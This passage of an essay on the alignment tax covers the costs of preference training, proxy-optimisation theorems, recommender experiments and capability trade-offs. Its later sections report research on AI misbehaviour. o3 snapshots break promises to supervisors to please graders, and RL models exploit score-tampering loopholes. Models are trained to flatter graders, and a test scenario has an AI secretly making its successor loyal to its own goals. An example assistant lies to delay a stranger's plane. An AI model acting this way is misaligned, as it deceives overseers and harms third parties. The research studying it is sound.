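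The other alignment taxes increase the amount value learning must earn to pay for itself. If preference training delays the launch by two months and the model is still replaced on the same date, the company has only 18 months of sales. If the trained model also needs 10% more computing power per request, serving costs rise from 50 to 55 cents for each dollar of sales.

| What preference training costs | Rise in monthly revenue needed to break even |
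|---|---|
| \$100 million | 10% |
| \$100 million and a two-month delay | 22% |
| \$100 million and 10% more computing power per request | 22% |
| All of these | 36% |

Even 36% doesn't look difficult when the alternative is selling a base model that answers a question with another question. But even if preference training breaks even, the company may prefer another investment. Suppose spending \$100 million on preference training would raise revenue by 12% and net \$20 million, while spending the same amount on more pre-training would raise revenue by 15% and net \$50 million. A company that can afford only one gives up \$30 million by choosing preference training. Another reader of the 2024 essay made this objection, and would still call that \$30 million an alignment tax.

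The calculation also doesn't show how much value learning a company will pay for. Suppose the first \$100 million raises revenue by 60%, and a second \$100 million, spent on finding out whether the model's advice still looks good to users a year later, would add another 4%. That 4% would be \$80 million in sales, or \$40 million after serving costs, which is less than the \$100 million spent, so the company stops after the first \$100 million.

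### Failures that buyers can see

Market discipline works well for failures that buyers can see. If a product cooks the family cat, the owner finds out the same evening, knows which product did it and tells everyone she knows. Supporters of the optimistic view generally concede that failures buyers can't see need another remedy. If a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested, a buyer can't distinguish it from a trustworthy model and won't pay more for the trustworthy one. The 2024 essay accepts that RLHF probably won't scale to much more powerful systems, however well it sells now.

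Some alignment work also takes too long to pay off for a company that wants a return within twelve months. Anthropic invested early in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. In The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, says this work had no commercial value for at least its first four years.

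Amodei also qualifies the demand claim. He told Kahn that companies that make money from consumers' attention have an incentive to make their products addictive, and that selling to businesses fits better with safety. Less than three months later, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic's safety work makes "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" even harder to bear. Both statements can be true if only some of the safety work brings in customers, but he could hardly have made the second if all of it paid for itself.

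OpenAI calls the separation of safety and capability a false dichotomy, but adds that safety needs to progress faster relative to capability than it has so far. Developing methods that improve both doesn't guarantee this, because a method that improves each by 10% leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

Russell admits that learning values from behaviour is difficult because people are inconsistent, weak-willed and want different things from one another. These conflicting wants are also a commercial problem. In his 2017 talk, a robot leaves its hungry owner to make his own dinner because people in South Sudan need its help more. Few people would buy that robot. A digital assistant in the same talk finds that its owner's meeting with the secretary-general clashes with his twentieth wedding anniversary, so it delays the secretary-general's plane and blames a computer malfunction. Russell wants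 machines to respect everybody's preferences, but the owner is the customer, and he may well recommend an assistant that got him to his anniversary dinner at someone else's expense.

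## The case that markets reward only a shallow form of value learning

In 2020 Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, scored ten areas of AI research by how neglected he thought they were. Preference learning, or learning what people prefer in a form that can guide an AI system, got 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 out of 10 for 2020, the lowest score of any area that year. He forecast 0 for 2030. He reasoned that the advertising industry has always depended on preference learning, so somebody would keep funding the research.

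Critch agrees with the optimists up to this point. But when he scored each area by how much it would help prevent human extinction, he gave preference learning 1 out of 10. He expected companies to use it mainly to model consumers "just well enough" to create products they want to use or advertisements they want to click on. Critch calls the scores entirely subjective, and a low score for preventing extinction doesn't show that preference learning serves customers badly. His forecast about funding looks right so far, since the leading AI companies all adopted preference training.

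In the Future of Life Institute interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Critch said that getting an AI system to do what one customer wants would not be neglected "because it's so profitable". He counted the Netflix challenge, a contest to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem. He expected continued neglect of work that is both hard and unprofitable, such as getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. He compared this to pollution, where someone drives to work because she gains a good deal and does only a little harm to everybody. Russell's assistant, which delays a stranger's plane to get its owner to dinner, is the same kind of case.

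A market that serves only customers would reward only a shallow form of value learning, even if it served them well. People who hold the third view usually doubt that markets do serve customers well.

### Tasks, values and ideals

An AI system could learn to serve a person's task preferences, their values, or an idealised version of those values. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to write an angry message to his brother about an unpaid loan. His task preference is for a short, cutting message with no spelling mistakes. His values include his relationship with his brother, which he would be sorry to lose over money. His idealised values are the ones he would hold if he knew more and had thought for longer, and they might lead him to forgive the loan. If he sleeps on it and decides not to send anything, he has acted on his considered preferences, which draw on things he didn't mention in his request.

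Companies can train for task preferences fairly easily. A labeller can compare two drafts of the message in a minute, and the man will pay for the better one. But she can't judge whether he should send it, because that depends on things about the two brothers that no labeller knows. A company that wanted to train for idealised values would also have to choose a method for identifying them, and then sell people conclusions they don't yet accept.

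The line between tasks and values isn't sharp. An assistant that suggests waiting until morning to send a message may keep more customers than one that just writes it, and an optimist would expect companies to discover this. Optimists and skeptics disagree about how far beyond the task customers will pay a company to go, and how much harm results if the company goes no further.

### A score that leaves something out

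*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect harm. It describes the world by $L$ attributes that a person cares about, such as her health or her friendships. She wants more of each, but resources are limited, so past some point more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a floor below which it can't fall. She gives the work to a machine but scores it on only some of the attributes, and the machine raises that score as far as it can.

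Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the score ends up at its minimum. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, illustrates this with two goods, happiness and beauty. The same sums work for a video feed that offers an amount $x$ of fun and an amount $y$ of useful information. Its true value to the viewer is $x + y$, and the limit on resources is

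$$2^x + 2^y \le 20, \qquad x \ge 0,\; y \ge 0$$

The company can measure only fun, so it maximises $x$. It starts at 3 of each and, for illustration, uses up spare resources before cutting any information.

| | Fun (the score) | Information | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Some information cut | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
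| Most information cut | 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Score at its maximum | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

The score rises at every step, while the true value rises and then falls. The best possible feed has 3.32 of each good and a true value of 6.64. Near the end, the company gives up 0.7 of information for 0.05 of fun.

The second theorem, on how far true value can fall, assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or very bad. (Formally, for any given level of value, the feasible states at least that good must form a compact set.) Diminishing returns on each attribute are one way to meet this condition. Then, for any level of value, however low, optimising the score eventually takes true value below that level if the floor on a missing attribute is low enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising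 revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Its designers score only the first two. The feed improves for a while and then becomes worse than it was at the start, and the same happens with any other pair.

### Objections to the theorem

Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second does not capture what goes wrong. The second theorem shows that optimising the score would be disastrous if the floors were low, but they may not be. If the feed starts at 2 of each good instead of 3, the company still ends at 4.25, which is now better than the 4 it began with. The condition is also too strong, because it excludes anyone for whom there is a limit to how bad things can be, and proxies can plainly fail such people too.

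Neth proposes two conditions. If every best state has at least one unscored attribute above its floor, maximising the score never reaches a best state. If some unscored attribute is above its floor today, and every state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's, maximising the score eventually leaves people worse off than they are now. The feed that starts at 3 meets both conditions, and the feed that starts at 2 meets only the first. Neth finds both conditions plausible for the real world, but they describe only the long run, and the model does not show how soon the damage begins.

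For commercial AI, the theorem's most doubtful assumption is that the score never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a person who keeps replacing the score, always including the attributes that currently matter most, can keep improving things. Neth objects that this requires her to measure every attribute, in which case she hardly needs a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of using the best score available, stopping when things seem to be getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving. Companies revise their scores all the time, so the theorem doesn't settle whether they can tell when users are worse off, or whether they lose money when that happens.

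### A user with two minds

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show each person, have the longest commercial record of learning preferences. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system* describes one that picks and orders videos by predicting which ones a user is most likely to engage with, for example by clicking, commenting, sharing or continuing to watch.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a platform to a party host. A guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that she loves crisps and refills it, but she was hoping he would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right.

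Their model gives the user an impulsive self and a thoughtful self, and counts only the thoughtful self's utility as hers. While she is still interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to her on average, and after each item she stays interested with probability $q$. The time she spends on an item would be worth $W$ to her elsewhere. After any item, the impulsive self moves straight on to the next one, before she can think about leaving, with probability $p$. They call $p$ the content's moreishness.

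A session therefore has a part she wants and a part she doesn't. She wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v - W$ from each. Once she has had enough, she stays for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average and loses $W$ on each:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad\qquad \text{session length} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

She anticipates all this and visits only if her expected utility is at least zero. Suppose an item is worth 2, her time is worth 1, and she stays interested with probability 0.9.

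| Content | Average session, in items | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Not moreish ($p = 0$) | 10 | 10 |
| $p = 0.5$ | 11 | 9 |
| $p = 0.8$ | 14 | 6 |
| $p = 0.9$ | 19 | 1 |
| $p = 10/11$ | 20 | 0 |
| Not moreish, but more interesting ($q = 0.95$) | 20 | 20 |

An average session of 20 items can give a user a utility of 20 or zero, and a platform that sees only session lengths can't tell which. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the level that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility. If moreishness rises any further, she quits, so engagement climbs steadily and then collapses.

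Moreish content can also be better. If an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 2 towards 3, the user's utility is highest in sessions of about 12 items. Engagement still peaks in sessions of nearly 30 items, where her utility is again zero.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy. It fails because it takes their behaviour as evidence of what they want, and a charity that ran a feed the same way would fail too. This complicates the complaint about markets, since better incentives would not be enough without better evidence. Whether a user comes back is some evidence, but in the model she comes back whenever a visit is worth more than zero, so her return can't distinguish a visit worth 1 from one worth 20.

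### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how far engagement departs from what people say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from, and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

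Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked to the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Its political tweets were also much angrier (0.75) and more hostile to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side (0.17). Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking makes people spend more time on the platform.

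So people spent more time with a ranking whose choices they barely preferred overall and liked less in politics. This gives some support to the third view, but people still preferred the algorithm by 0.06, whereas Kleinberg's user gets nothing from her visit. The sample was also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall, and the comparison covers a single moment for each person.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, which overlapped less with the engagement-maximising feed than randomly generated feeds did. Together with the Twitter result, this suggests that engagement is a poorer guide to what people want in news and politics than elsewhere.

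What people say they want is a proxy too. Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by each user's answers and got a list that was less angry and less partisan. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Some people may endorse this on reflection, but a quick yes or no about a tweet doesn't show that they do. (The young adults' own news feeds didn't narrow their exposure to opposing views in this way, so the effect isn't inevitable.)

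### What platforms gain by asking

Platforms look beyond clicks and often benefit from doing so, contrary to the simplest form of the third view, which implies they have no reason to. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with staff from seven large platforms and presents the discussion alongside published and leaked results.

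Ranking by predicted engagement keeps people on a platform longer than showing the newest posts first. When Facebook and Instagram moved some users to a roughly chronological feed in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. But adding other signals can further increase retention, the rate at which users keep coming back. Facebook removed several measures of quality, including its penalties for clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month the group was seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube gave lower rankings to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time fell by 0.5% in the first three weeks. By three months it had recovered and passed that of the comparison group.

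Platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launching it. A test that short would have led YouTube to drop a change that later benefited it, and Facebook to conclude that its clickbait penalties were losing users' attention. A company can therefore neglect its users' preferences by mistake and against its own interest, because it measures too soon.

A platform can get closer to what users think by surveying them. Five of the seven platforms already asked people about individual posts and trained models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform reported a typical correlation of only 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Several said that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, though not every survey was. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this relationship.

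*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asked a random sample of viewers to rate how well a video matched their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. When Meta's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as a true interest, they were right 48.3% of the time. A small model trained on the survey answers was right 63.2% of the time. Meta added the model's predictions to its ranking system and tested the result on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and retention improved. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports similar gains from a survey about users' intention to return, although the experiment in the published version lasted only 14 days.

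This is good evidence for the optimists, and it refutes the claim that markets reward only predicting clicks. Asking people what they wanted cost money, but it made the product better and more profitable, much as Christiano's reply about long-term planning would lead us to expect.

Meta's viewer surveys don't show that markets reward learning people's considered preferences. Meta asked viewers about a video they had just watched, and they might well say it matched their interests even if, on reflection, they would rather not watch such videos. A high predicted score also gives a video a "modest boost" among many other considerations. And if a platform judges each survey question by whether it raises retention, it would reject one that led to a feed people valued more but visited less.

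Ranking changes have hardly affected broader measures of how people's lives are going. Cunningham and colleagues report that they usually shift well-being or political polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 about a large change meant to promote meaningful interaction, and found no difference in general well-being. Perhaps ranking matters less to people's lives than its critics think. Experiments on individuals also miss some effects, because changing the ranking for everyone changes what people choose to post.

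Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, studied what a platform would lose by promoting content that engagement ranking neglects. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five alternatives, which favoured posts that bridge political divides or added reliable news. A browser extension delivered the alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2, while time on X rose by 0.32. People reported slightly worse experiences, and their well-being didn't change.

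The commercial cost was tiny, which counts against the view that platforms are forced to divide people. But users didn't enjoy the feeds more. The small benefit went largely to society, and Critch would expect a company not to pursue that kind of benefit even when it costs almost nothing.

### What would settle the matter for recommenders

The experiments so far compare engagement ranking with something slightly different from the ranking users would choose on reflection. A decisive experiment would compare that reflective ranking with the one that keeps the most users. A platform could randomly assign people to one or the other for a year or more. To build the reflective ranking, it would need evidence from outside the session. It could ask people a month later which videos they were glad to have watched, and also ask what they care about in general. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking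 Algorithms* (2025) describes a way of using such answers, re-ranking a user's own Twitter feed by the values she put first in a questionnaire.

If both groups stayed equally long and were equally glad they had, the optimists would be right that long-run retention is a good enough stand-in for considered preferences in recommenders. If the second group valued the platform more but brought in less money, the third view would be right, and the difference in revenue would be the cost of deeper value learning.

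Offering people a choice of feeds would be a much weaker test. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document on an option to hide the number of likes on posts. Only 0.72% of users switched the option on when it was off by default, but 35% left it on when it was on by default. The default made such a difference that neither figure can be taken as what users really want.

The experiment would also have to be very large. A simple trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each group for a difference of 0.01. Stray and colleagues received 3,739 responses to their final survey. Companies like Meta, which can test a change on 10 million people, are best able to run the experiment, but they would also have to act on an unwelcome result.

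Even a clear result would apply most directly to products funded by advertising. A chatbot's subscribers pay for it themselves, which may give its maker better reasons to serve them, but subscribers too may reward sycophancy over help.

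## Whether training for values costs capability, and the reverse

If preference training made a chatbot noticeably worse at maths or translation, a company would have to choose between a capable product and an obliging one. Researchers have measured this effect since 2021 and found some losses, mostly small in large models, and some gains. More recently, they have asked whether training for capability makes a model less likely to do what people want.

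### The first measurements

The earliest results were encouraging. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) found that modest interventions such as prompting helped large models more than small ones and did not reduce the large models' performance.

A few months later, OpenAI found that its labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples. But preference training had made the model worse than GPT-3 at answering questions about a passage (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), picking the sensible continuation of a story (HellaSwag) and translating French into English. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* calls such losses an "alignment tax" and warns that developers may not adopt a technique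 if the tax is high.

OpenAI mixed prediction back into the reinforcement learning stage by adding updates that raised the probability the model gave to ordinary pre-training text. This recovered most of the lost performance without making labellers like the answers any less. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but stayed behind on SQuAD, DROP and translation. OpenAI also tried a larger $\beta$, the penalty for departing from the starting model, but this lowered the reward a good deal and never fully restored scores on SQuAD and DROP. Presumably the penalty constrains the model only on the reinforcement learning prompts, while pre-training text also exercises skills that those prompts don't use.

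For the largest InstructGPT, the whole procedure took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. Leike's estimate of 5–20% of development cost is higher because it includes labellers and researchers' time.

It is also unclear how much OpenAI's customers would have minded the remaining losses. A customer who needs facts pulled out of contracts might well mind, but classification and question answering, which benchmarks like SQuAD test, made up about 18% of what customers used the models for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. OpenAI also trained two more copies of GPT-3 on large collections of benchmark-style tasks, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to one 78% of the time and to the other 79%.

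### Larger models lose less

A month after OpenAI's paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported how the tax changes with model size. Bai and colleagues trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to be helpful and harmless, and averaged their scores on seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading. The small models' scores fell sharply after this training. The two largest models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, scored higher than before without examples in the prompt, and about the same with them. Bai and colleagues point out that studying only small models would have led to the wrong conclusion.

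The gain disappears once the prompt includes examples, which suggests that much of it came from understanding what kind of answer was wanted. A programming test points the same way. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python and gave them the usual preference training, which contained almost no code. The large models got modestly better at writing functions, but a base model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better still, so preference training seems to have made an existing ability easier to use.

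Two things make the effect of size less certain. The labellers had been talking to 52-billion-parameter models, so their judgements may have suited large models better than small ones. The two companies also got opposite results on HellaSwag, where plain preference training lowered the scores of OpenAI's models and raised those of Anthropic's large ones. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's, so size is probably not the whole explanation.

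By GPT-4, preference training had more or less stopped lowering average exam scores. OpenAI tested the model on the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection before and after this training, and the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores of 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The report did find that the training made the model's calibration worse.

### Why calibration suffers

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. GPT-4's base model was very well calibrated, and preference training made its calibration noticeably worse. Pretraining and preference training have different objectives.

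Suppose a model meets many exam questions that look alike to it, and on these answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to A. The average loss in pre-training is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ is exactly 0.7. To predict text well, a model has to match how often things happen.

Now train the model with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus $\beta$ times the distance from the starting model. A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3. If distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the usual measure in preference training, the best $p$ satisfies

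$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\times e^{(0.7-0.3)/\beta}$$

| | Probability given to A | Right answers, if the model picks by its own probabilities | Pre-training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 58% | 0.61 |
| $\beta = 0.4$ | 86% | 65% | 0.70 |
| $\beta = 0.2$ | 95% | 68% | 0.91 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 99% | 70% | 1.46 |

With no penalty, the model would always answer A. The evidence for A never changes, so a model that gives A a probability of 99% is badly overconfident, even though it gets more questions right. An examiner who counts only the most likely answer would give every row 70%, so exam marks can stay flat while calibration gets worse.

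The last column matters for anyone who judges models by perplexity. The trained model scores worse on perplexity because its developers trained it to do something other than match the distribution of text. Bai and colleagues saw the same narrowing in ordinary writing. Their trained models were less than a tenth as likely as the originals to complete "The CEO was a" with a word like "father".

So preference training does reduce predictive capability somewhat, in the strict sense. This doesn't affect a customer who only wants the best answer. But if a diagnosis that is 70% likely to be right appears 95% likely, a doctor deciding whether to order another test has worse information, and she may not be able to tell.

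### Teaching values during pre-training

Developers can also teach values earlier, through the text a base model learns to predict. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. One model got ordinary web text. For another, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face high-stakes choices and behave well. These were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction. A third model got documents in which AI systems behave badly, and a fourth got web text with most talk of AI filtered out.

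They then gave each model 4,174 scenarios, each with a well-behaved option and a tempting bad one. In one, an AI system designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. On scenarios like those in the synthetic documents, the ordinary model picked the bad option 45% of the time, and the model with good examples picked it 9%. Filtering out talk of AI lowered the rate less, to 31%, and bad examples raised it only to 51%. On scenarios that the documents didn't cover, good examples lowered the rate from 40% to 6%.

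The method lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. It needs no change to the training algorithm, and most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a company could apply it to a base model it already has. Even after both models had the same preference training and were prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still picked the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the added documents.

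A four-point loss would matter to a company that advertises its benchmark scores. But these were small models, below the 13 billion parameters at which Bai and colleagues saw gains from a different kind of training, and the loss may not be the same in a much larger model. The benefit is also uncertain, because a model's choice between two written options shows what it predicts an AI assistant would do, and the model may act differently as an agent with real files and deadlines.

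### Choosing which preferences to train on

Most attempts to reduce the alignment tax limit how far training moves the model's parameters or, as OpenAI did, repeat old training material. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) instead remove the comparisons that do the most damage. Their method, BALIGN, works with direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Before training, BALIGN gives each pair of answers three risk scores.

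The reference margin is the starting model's average log-probability per token for the preferred answer minus its average for the rejected one. If the margin is large and positive, the model already favours the preferred answer, so training on the pair changes parameters but teaches almost nothing. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong, deeply embedded tendency towards the rejected answer. In both cases, the pair gets a high risk score.

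Differences in answer length can distort preference training when the algorithm compares total log-probabilities. Suppose a preferred answer has 300 tokens, a rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's total rises by 3 and the rejected answer's by 1, so the gap between them grows by 2. The algorithm counts this as progress, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Pairs of very unequal length therefore produce large, uninformative updates.

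BALIGN's last score measures how much the vocabulary of each pair overlaps with that of a sample of general training data, giving more weight to rare words. Kim and colleagues argue that training on pairs with similar vocabulary changes the same parameters that general skills use, while pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary can teach preferences without interfering with those skills.

BALIGN puts the three scores on a common scale, combines them, ranks all the pairs, drops the riskiest and trains on a fixed share of the rest. To test each score separately, Kim and colleagues used it to sort the data into groups from lowest to highest risk, then trained a model on each group. The table below covers the first four groups. Each cell gives the loss in general capability followed by the gain in alignment, both in points.

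| Group | By reference margin | By length difference | By vocabulary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |

Of the three measures, the reference margin works best. Models learn the same amount from the lowest-risk group and the fourth group, but lose ten times as much capability when trained on the fourth. Length helps less consistently. Vocabulary overlap predicts how much a model learns but, in these results, not how much it forgets, which is a problem for the argument about shared parameters.

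Every loss in the table is below 2 points, so preference training of this kind need not reduce capability much. But "alignment" here means only that the model gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred, on pairs it has not seen. Serving anyone's considered preferences is a much more ambitious goal, and nobody knows whether training for it would reduce capability as little.

### Helpfulness, refusals and honesty

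People often quote a single alignment tax for training that has several aims. The evidence of a negative tax is strongest for helpfulness, which InstructGPT's labellers mostly rewarded. Leike notes that the customer preferences he cites leave out content restrictions, which may carry their own tax when a model refuses a legitimate request.

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, which let them measure the conflict between the two directly. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on harmlessness did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. This makes sense because the most helpful reply to some requests, such as a request for a bank robbery plan, is also harmful. Models trained only for helpfulness were also far easier to prompt into bad behaviour.

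The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness shrinks as models get larger. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times as much weight, a reward model with 13 million parameters lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while one with 52 billion lost 1.5%. They suggest that large models are better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones. If so, much of the helpfulness lost to refusals comes from misjudging what the user wants, and more capable models should lose less of it. Correctly refusing to help with a robbery will still leave that user dissatisfied, but the training is meant to produce such refusals.

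At first, training for honesty seemed to take little away from capability. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time. Bai and colleagues told their labellers that lying isn't helpful, and their large models improved on a test of truthfulness, though the researchers doubted that human feedback was the best way to teach honesty. OpenAI had also asked labellers to reward humility, and InstructGPT learned to hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict this.

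Honesty lowers an agent's score when telling the truth means failing the task. An agent that has promised not to use a certain tool, and then finds it can't finish without it, must break its promise or admit failure. An automatic test of whether the task was completed gives no credit for admitting failure. Anyone who measures the alignment tax by tasks completed will count the agent's honesty as a loss of capability, and a developer who trains on the same test will train the agent to be less honest.

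### Whether capability training erodes values

OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this effect in o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader, which is an automatic test or another model, scores a model's work. The model might learn to do what its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. The two behaviours look identical as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

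To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what the model believed about its grader. Saying so in the prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may find the claim implausible or recognise a test. Instead they trained the model further on invented papers, news articles and textbooks that took the claim for granted. They made two copies. In one copy's documents the grader prefers some feature $f$, such as a particular way of writing loops in code, while the developer prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents reverse the two. The short version of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines the result as

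$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the developer wants } f$$

Using two copies matters because a single copy that started writing loops the grader's way might only have inferred that users like them too, or might have read so much about them that they came to mind more often. When the two copies hold opposite beliefs, a large positive gap means that the model follows the grader against the developer.

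Højmark and colleagues ran this on several snapshots from a capability-focused training run of o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. The gap changed much less when the documents set users against the developer, or set either of them against a fictional EU law, so training had not simply made the model more obedient to everyone.

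They then used honesty as the feature. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to finish the job.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

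The late snapshot broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did in the first column. This fits a model that assumes graders want the job finished and becomes honest once it learns otherwise. Both beliefs made the early snapshot break its promise less often, probably because the documents mention honesty so much.

The method also passed some checks on models whose leanings were already known. Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests. That version's average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to flatter the user, one to flatter the grader and one to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy had been trained to flatter.

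This is the best evidence so far that training for capability can weaken a model's regard for what people want, but it comes from one run, before the safety training that a finished product receives. It also doesn't show that only checkable rewards have this effect, since a model could learn to please a reward model in the same way. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with published snapshots from before and after training on checkable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but the result is evidence against the idea that training on checkable rewards automatically leads to reward-seeking.

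Simpler cheating is more widespread. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) trained models with reinforcement learning in four kinds of game with a hidden loophole, such as a score the model could tamper with or a test it marked itself. The models often learned to use the loophole without being told to.

### Why variety might matter

One explanation for the difference between o3 and Olmo is the variety of their training. *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model to argue that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose each training environment has its own trick that raises the pass rate there by 40 points, while guessing what the grader checks raises it by 2 points everywhere. Training strengthens a habit roughly in proportion to the extra reward it earns over the whole run. With 10 environments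 of equal size, each trick earns an average of 4 points and guessing earns 2, so the model learns the tricks first and guessing then adds little. With 20 environments, each trick also earns 2. With 100, each trick earns only 0.4 and guessing still earns 2, so training strengthens guessing more than any single trick.

In the toy model, guessing can win even if it starts out very rare, provided the training is varied enough. This is uncomfortable for developers, because they also use varied training to get models that can handle unfamiliar work.

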